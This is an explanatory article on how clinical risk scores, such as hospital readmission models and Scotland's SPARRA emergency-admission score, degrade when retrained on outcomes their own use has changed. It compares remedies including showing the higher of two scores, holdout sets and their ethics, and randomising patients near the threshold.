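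Suppose staff give no extra help to patients with a score of 10%, and for every three points above that, they give enough help to lower the risk by one point. The slope is then −1/3. The table follows the group with an untreated risk of 30%.

| Model | Score with gradual help | Risk after that help | Score with a 25% threshold | Risk after that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 23.3% | 30% | 20% |
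| First update | 23.3% | 25.6% | 20% | 30% |
| Second update | 25.6% | 24.8% | 30% | 20% |
| Third update | 24.8% | 25.1% | 20% | 30% |

With gradual help, the score settles at 25% and from then on correctly predicts the share of these patients who return. But the patients are worse off than under the original score of 30%, because they get enough help to prevent only 100 readmissions among the 2,000, down from 133. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample showing that naive updating can settle without making the best use of a limited budget.

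The theorem assumes an idealised hospital where each model fits the latest data perfectly and ignores older data, new patients arrive in each period from an unchanging population, and staff always respond to a given score in the same way. The response must also be smooth, so the theorem does not cover a strict 25% threshold, although simple arithmetic gives the same alternation. Real responses are probably smoother than the written rule, because some doctors act at 20% and others ignore a score of 35%. A gradual loss of help is therefore more likely than a programme that visibly switches on and off, and it is harder to notice.

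Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In an example with artificial data, Liley and colleagues replaced a crude model, which gave every patient one of two scores, with logistic regression. If nobody had acted on the scores, the average error would have fallen from 0.124 to 0.056. Because staff acted strongly on the crude model's scores, the logistic regression was fitted to altered outcomes, and its average error was 0.197. A hospital comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would probably keep the crude model.

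### Two simulations and what followed

Simulations with clinical data gave a similar result. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam and colleagues simulated clinicians who trust a model, so that its predictions affect the outcomes in the next round of training data. The model got worse with repeated updates.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate how much a model worsens when retrained on data its use has altered. They simulated clinicians acting on a model that predicts death, varied how often the clinicians followed it and how well the treatment worked, and then retrained the model once. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining.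 The retrained model had trouble telling survivors from patients who died, because patients saved by treatment looked like those who died but were recorded as survivors.

Using one model can also spoil the data for another. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when Vaid and colleagues trained it after simulating the use of a kidney injury model. A hospital's sepsis alert or falls programme could affect a readmission score in the same way, even if nobody has yet acted on the score. The losses depend on the treatment effects the researchers assumed, and phone calls after discharge are unlikely to change outcomes as much as intensive care does. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case and suggested that hospitals record how staff use their models.

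More recent research has mostly looked for ways to avoid the problem. Some of it is about when to update a score. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* describes AMUSE, a method that is trained on simulated episodes of drift to determine when an update is worthwhile. Most of the work on feedback is about which patients' data to use, and much of it began with a single Scottish score.

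### The Scottish score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, whether or not they have been in hospital recently. Despite its name, it doesn't predict readmission within 30 days. About one Scottish resident in 14 had an emergency admission in the year to March 2022.

Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80% of the population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their own patients and offer extra care to those at high risk. They have had access to version 3 since 2012, and its formula has not changed in that time. It consists of four logistic regressions, one each for frail older people, people with long-term conditions, younger people who have visited an emergency department, and children. Anyone who fits more than one group gets the highest of their scores.

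Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, describe version 4 of the score, which replaces version 3. They trained it on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, combining several machine learning methods. They also changed the target to emergency admission or death within a year, so that a death at home would not count as a good outcome. Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died within a year than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3.

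The comparison slightly favours version 4. About 5% of the events were deaths without an earlier admission, which version 3 was not designed to predict. More importantly, GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the years the data came from. If they used those scores to prevent admissions, the scores would look too high for the patients they helped, while version 4 would have been trained on the lower admission rates that resulted.

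The score's developers also describe this danger. Suppose repeated courses of antibiotics raise a patient's version 3 score, and GPs respond by seeing such patients more often, which keeps them out of hospital. In the data for version 4, repeated antibiotics then seem to add little risk. If version 4 replaces version 3, these patients get lower scores, and their GPs may stop the extra visits that were protecting them. In symbols, version 3 estimated P(admission | *X*), and version 4 estimates P(admission | *X*, GPs have seen version 3).

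Nobody knows how large this effect is. GPs all over Scotland can use version 3 as they see fit, so there is no group of Scottish patients known to be unaffected by it that could serve as a comparison. The closest evidence is the Welsh trial of PRISM, in which giving practices a similar score did not reduce emergency admissions and may have slightly increased them. If Scottish GPs responded in the same way, version 4 would underestimate risk very little and might overestimate it.

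### Showing the higher of two scores

According to Liley and colleagues, GPs would ideally act on version 3, then consult version 4 and act on that. Version 4 would then be used in the situation it was trained on, where GPs had already responded to version 3. Nobody expects busy doctors to do this, so the developers propose showing them only the higher of the two scores.

In the example with 10,000 patients, the old model gives the flagged group a score of 30% and the retrained one gives 20%. Showing the higher of the two scores keeps these patients in the programme and lets the new model add people the old one missed.

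Using the higher of the two scores loses some accuracy. Suppose a patient's true risk is 20%, and the two versions give 17% and 23%, each wrong by chance. The GP sees 23%. Across many patients, this makes the scores too high on average. The developers found only a mild loss of calibration and AUROC. But they measured this on the same altered data, so some of the apparent loss could be the intended effect of the correction.

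The loss would affect how GPs interpret a score. NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* explains that patients with a score of 50% generally have a 1 in 2 chance of emergency admission in the coming year. That would no longer be quite true if GPs were shown the higher of two scores. The explanation also doesn't specify what care the prediction assumes, so a GP can't tell whether the risk is with or without extra help.

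The rule protects only against scores that are too low, so it would make matters worse if use of version 3 had increased admissions. It also can't reflect a real fall in risk. If a new drug lowered a group's untreated risk from 30% to 20%, the old score would keep these patients at 30% for as long as the hospital used it. And if the hospital adds version 5 to the other two, the highest of three scores will overstate risk more than the highest of two.

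It is unclear whether GPs now see version 4. In December 2024 it was due to launch that year, but in April 2026 Vallejos Group, which helped develop the score, still described version 4 as coming soon. The group describes it as replacing version 3 and doesn't mention showing the higher of the two scores. If version 4 has replaced version 3 outright, Scotland has carried out a naive update.

### Who would lose from a naive update

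A naive update lowers the scores of patients who had high scores, got help and benefited from it. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) compared version 3 across groups of the Scottish population. Its results suggest which groups such an update could harm most, although the paper didn't study updating.

Older people had much higher scores than younger ones, and people in the most deprived fifth of areas had higher scores than those in the least deprived fifth. Part of the gap between areas came directly from using deprivation as an input. Version 3 was well calibrated in nearly all groups, so these were mostly real differences in risk. Liley's team found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived tenth of areas had about the same admission rate as 70-year-olds in the least deprived three-tenths. If GPs acted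 on high scores equally often and equally well everywhere, older and poorer patients would lose the most from a naive update.

People in deprived areas miss more GP appointments, so extra care from GPs may have prevented fewer of their admissions. If so, their scores would fall less in the update, and the patients who lost extra care would be those it had helped most.

A new model can pick up such differences only through its inputs. SPARRA uses deprivation but not whether somebody lives in a town or the countryside. Suppose urban GPs act on high scores and cut their patients' risk from 30% to 20%, while rural GPs don't. If the two groups of patients are equally large, a model that can't distinguish them will give both a score of 25%. The rural patients' risk is still 30%, so their score is too low because urban patients were helped.

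The effect of a score's use on its data may be especially strong for patients with scores of 40 to 60. Thoma and colleagues report that GPs once had a financial incentive to review these patients, in the hope of finding people they did not already know to be at risk. Version 4 improved on version 3's calibration most at risks of around 50%. If version 3's scores were too high in that range, successful reviews could be part of the reason, although version 3's simpler method could also explain it. Anyone updating SPARRA should examine that range before treating the improvement as entirely good.

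Thoma and colleagues also found that among people scoring below any given cut-off, emergency admissions were more common in those over 65 than in those under 25, and in towns than in the countryside. A naive update would add to these missed cases by moving more high-risk people below the cut-off.

### Holding some patients out

In their 2021 paper, Liley and colleagues briefly suggested a different remedy, the holdout set. The hospital chooses some patients at random and doesn't calculate a score for them. Their doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist, and the hospital trains the next model only on these patients' outcomes.

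Held-out patients can still receive care from the programme, for example if a doctor arranges a phone call for one who seems frail. The new model therefore estimates risk under the care that doctors would give without a score. This equals untreated risk only if patients can't enter the programme except through the score.

A larger holdout set gives a better model but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as

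$$\ell(n)=k_1\,n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where *N* is the number of patients over the period in question and *n* is the number held out. The average cost of a patient without a score is *k*₁. The average cost of a patient whose care follows a model trained on *n* people is *k*₂(*n*), which falls as *n* grows, but by less and less. The best size is the point at which holding out one more patient does as much harm as the improved model does good for everyone else.

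Suppose a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year updates its model every five years, so *N* is 50,000. As in the worked example, 14% of patients are readmitted if nobody gets the programme, and 12% if the hospital uses a perfect score to choose who gets it. Suppose also that using a model trained on *n* patients leads to a readmission rate of 0.12 + 2/*n*. A model trained on 100 patients is then no better than having no score, and one trained on 1,000 leads to a rate of 12.2%. The table shows how many more readmissions there would be than if the hospital used a perfect score for every patient.

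| Patients held out | Extra readmissions among them | Extra readmissions from an imperfect model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 198 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| 2,236 | 45 | 43 | 87 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 8 | 208 |

The best holdout size is about 2,236, or 4.5% of patients. With a learning curve of this shape, the best size grows with the square root of *N*, so a health system 16 times as large would need to hold out only four times as many people. A small hospital therefore has to hold out a larger share of its patients. If the programme prevented only a tenth of readmissions, the best size would be the same, because the harm of having no score and the harm of a poor model would shrink by the same proportion. But the extra readmissions in the holdout set would fall from 45 to 13.

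Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They considered a population of 5 million with about 400,000 pregnancies in five years, in which doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk. The best holdout set was 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the pregnancies, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia across the whole population. A more flexible method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The totals differ by only eight cases, so the exact size hardly matters near the best size. The researchers advise erring on the large side, because expected cases can rise much faster when the set is too small.

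These figures are best taken as an illustration. The team didn't have the score's original data, so they used artificial data designed to resemble it. The paper also gives two different values for *k*₁, and it multiplies treated women's risk by 0.37, although it states that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its original level.

A stronger claim in the paper is that holdout sets beat every alternative when the population is large enough. With a holdout set, the total loss from imperfect scores can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), so the loss per patient shrinks towards zero. With naive updating or no updating, the total grows at least in proportion to *N*. In a simulation with steady drift, the loss rose gradually when the old model was kept and much faster with naive updating. With holdout sets it stayed low, apart from a brief rise whenever patients were held out.

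The proof assumes that risks keep drifting unpredictably and that a score's usefulness depends only on how close it is to the true risk. Readmission programmes don't meet the second assumption if a patient's risk is a poor guide to how much the programme would help them. The proof also concerns very large populations, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year.

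The formula assumes that the score has no effect on held-out patients, but in practice staff can learn from it. The case managers at Duke who had learned which patients the score flags would have treated held-out patients much like everyone else. Holding out whole wards or practices would reduce this problem, unless their staff had already used the score.

### Is it fair to withhold a score?

Doctors have a duty to use available information for the patient in front of them, but a holdout set withholds the score from some patients' doctors to benefit other people. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this objection seriously but reply that every option harms somebody. Without a holdout set, the next score will be less accurate for the whole population, and patients whose risk it underestimates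 may miss care they need.

A clinical trial is usually acceptable because experts don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this reasoning can't justify a holdout set. If care guided by the score is known to be better, held-out patients get worse care, and if it isn't better, the hospital has no reason to use a score. They instead defend holdout sets as a way to maintain a benefit that would otherwise decay, not to gain knowledge, but held-out patients may still get worse care.

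For readmission scores, though, they leave out the most common case, in which nobody knows whether the programme works. The randomised trials at Michigan, Charlotte and Camden were all inconclusive or showed no benefit. A hospital in that position can justify a holdout set as it would a trial. It can also use the holdout set as a trial, because comparing held-out patients with the rest shows whether the score and programme together prevent readmissions.

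Consent is harder. The authors discuss three ways of choosing the patients.

| Who goes without a score | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals chosen at random, without consent | The new model learns from a representative group | Patients may assume that their doctor has a score for them |
| Whole hospitals or areas chosen at random | Everyone in the same place gets the same care | Care depends on where people live, and a few areas may not represent the country |
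| Volunteers | Patients know what they are giving up and can change their minds | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the new model may be wrong for everyone else |

British law doesn't necessarily require a patient's consent before researchers use their records to train a model, although patients can opt out of research. Withholding a score goes further because it may affect the patient's own care. Chislett and colleagues think this can be justifiable without consent if the likely harm is small, but they warn that it could damage public trust and say that patients and doctors should help decide.

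They contrast SPARRA with Epic's sepsis model, which recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. SPARRA predicts emergency admission within a year, which is not an immediate danger, and a GP weighs the score alongside many other things, so withholding it would probably do little harm. Withholding a sepsis alert could kill a patient within hours, and they consider using a holdout set there a gross violation of research ethics.

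A readmission score is closer to SPARRA. If a programme works as well as Kaiser's seems to, leaving 40 high-risk patients out of it leads to about one extra readmission. A hospital with too few places has to leave some patients out anyway.

The case for holdout sets comes largely from one group of researchers. Liley and Aslett co-authored the 2021 theorem, the cost formula, the ethics paper and both SPARRA studies. They still trained SPARRA version 4 without a holdout set, because version 3 had already been available to every GP in Scotland for years.

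### Other ways to update

The table compares four ways of updating the score in the example, where the programme prevents a third of readmissions and all flagged patients have been getting it. Each column describes a different change since the old model was built. In the last column, patients have become sicker in a way that doesn't show in the old model's inputs.

| Method | Flagged patients, nothing has changed (untreated risk 30%) | Flagged patients, a new drug has helped (untreated risk 20%) | Unflagged patients who have become sicker (untreated risk 28%) |
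|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everyone | 20% | 13% | 28% |
| Keep the old model | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Show the higher score | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Retrain on a holdout set | 30% | 20% | 28% |

With a threshold of 25%, naive retraining goes wrong only in the first column, which is the most ordinary situation. There it takes the programme away from patients who need it. Keeping the old model avoids this mistake but misses the newly sick patients. Showing the higher of the two scores finds them, and its only error is to keep offering the programme to patients who no longer need it, which is a fairly minor mistake for a hospital that can't run a holdout set.

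Keeping the old model is also a reasonable option when risks change slowly. Liley's team trained a SPARRA-like model on data up to May 2014 and used it unchanged to calculate new scores until 2017. Its AUROC did not fall significantly. Scores calculated in 2014 and never refreshed became less accurate because people's health had changed. A hospital may therefore get most of the benefit of updating the model by recalculating scores from current records with the old one. The test covers only three years, all before COVID-19, and it can't show whether untreated risk stayed the same, since GPs were using SPARRA version 3 throughout.

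Modelling the treatment lets a hospital use all its patients' data without a holdout group. If half the flagged patients got the programme and the hospital recorded which ones and why, methods for estimating untreated risk can recover the 30%. Chislett and colleagues doubt this is practical in Britain, where most health services don't record the necessary details. Even a complete list of treatments would not show which ones a doctor chose because of the score. An American hospital with a well-defined programme and a good log is in a better position, but only if some flagged patients went without the programme.

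A hospital could also control the response instead of the data, by specifying exactly what staff must do at each score. Liley and colleagues show that it could then infer the underlying risk, at least if no unrecorded factors matter. But doctors would lose much of their discretion, and a score that determines treatment is more likely to count as a medical device.

A compromise is to randomise only near the threshold. Naive retraining changes who gets the programme only among patients with risks between *T* and *T*/(1 − *e*), so the hospital most needs unaltered outcomes for these patients. If *T* is 25% and the programme prevents a tenth of readmissions, the hospital could run a lottery among patients with scores of 25% to about 28% and enrol everyone above that. Patients at the highest risk would keep their places. If the programme prevents the same share of readmissions at every level of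 risk, the patients in the lottery also have the smallest expected benefit among those who would otherwise be enrolled.

Suppose 400 patients a year fall in that range and half of them go without the programme. The lottery would lead to about five extra readmissions a year. But a risk estimate from 200 patients is accurate only to within about six percentage points, so it would take many years to distinguish a group with a 26% risk from one with a 24% risk. The model can also use data from untreated patients just below the threshold, but neither group provides new information about the untreated risk of patients who score 60%. If the programme prevents a third of readmissions, the lottery has to extend to 37.5%, and it then includes many of the patients the hospital set up the programme to help.
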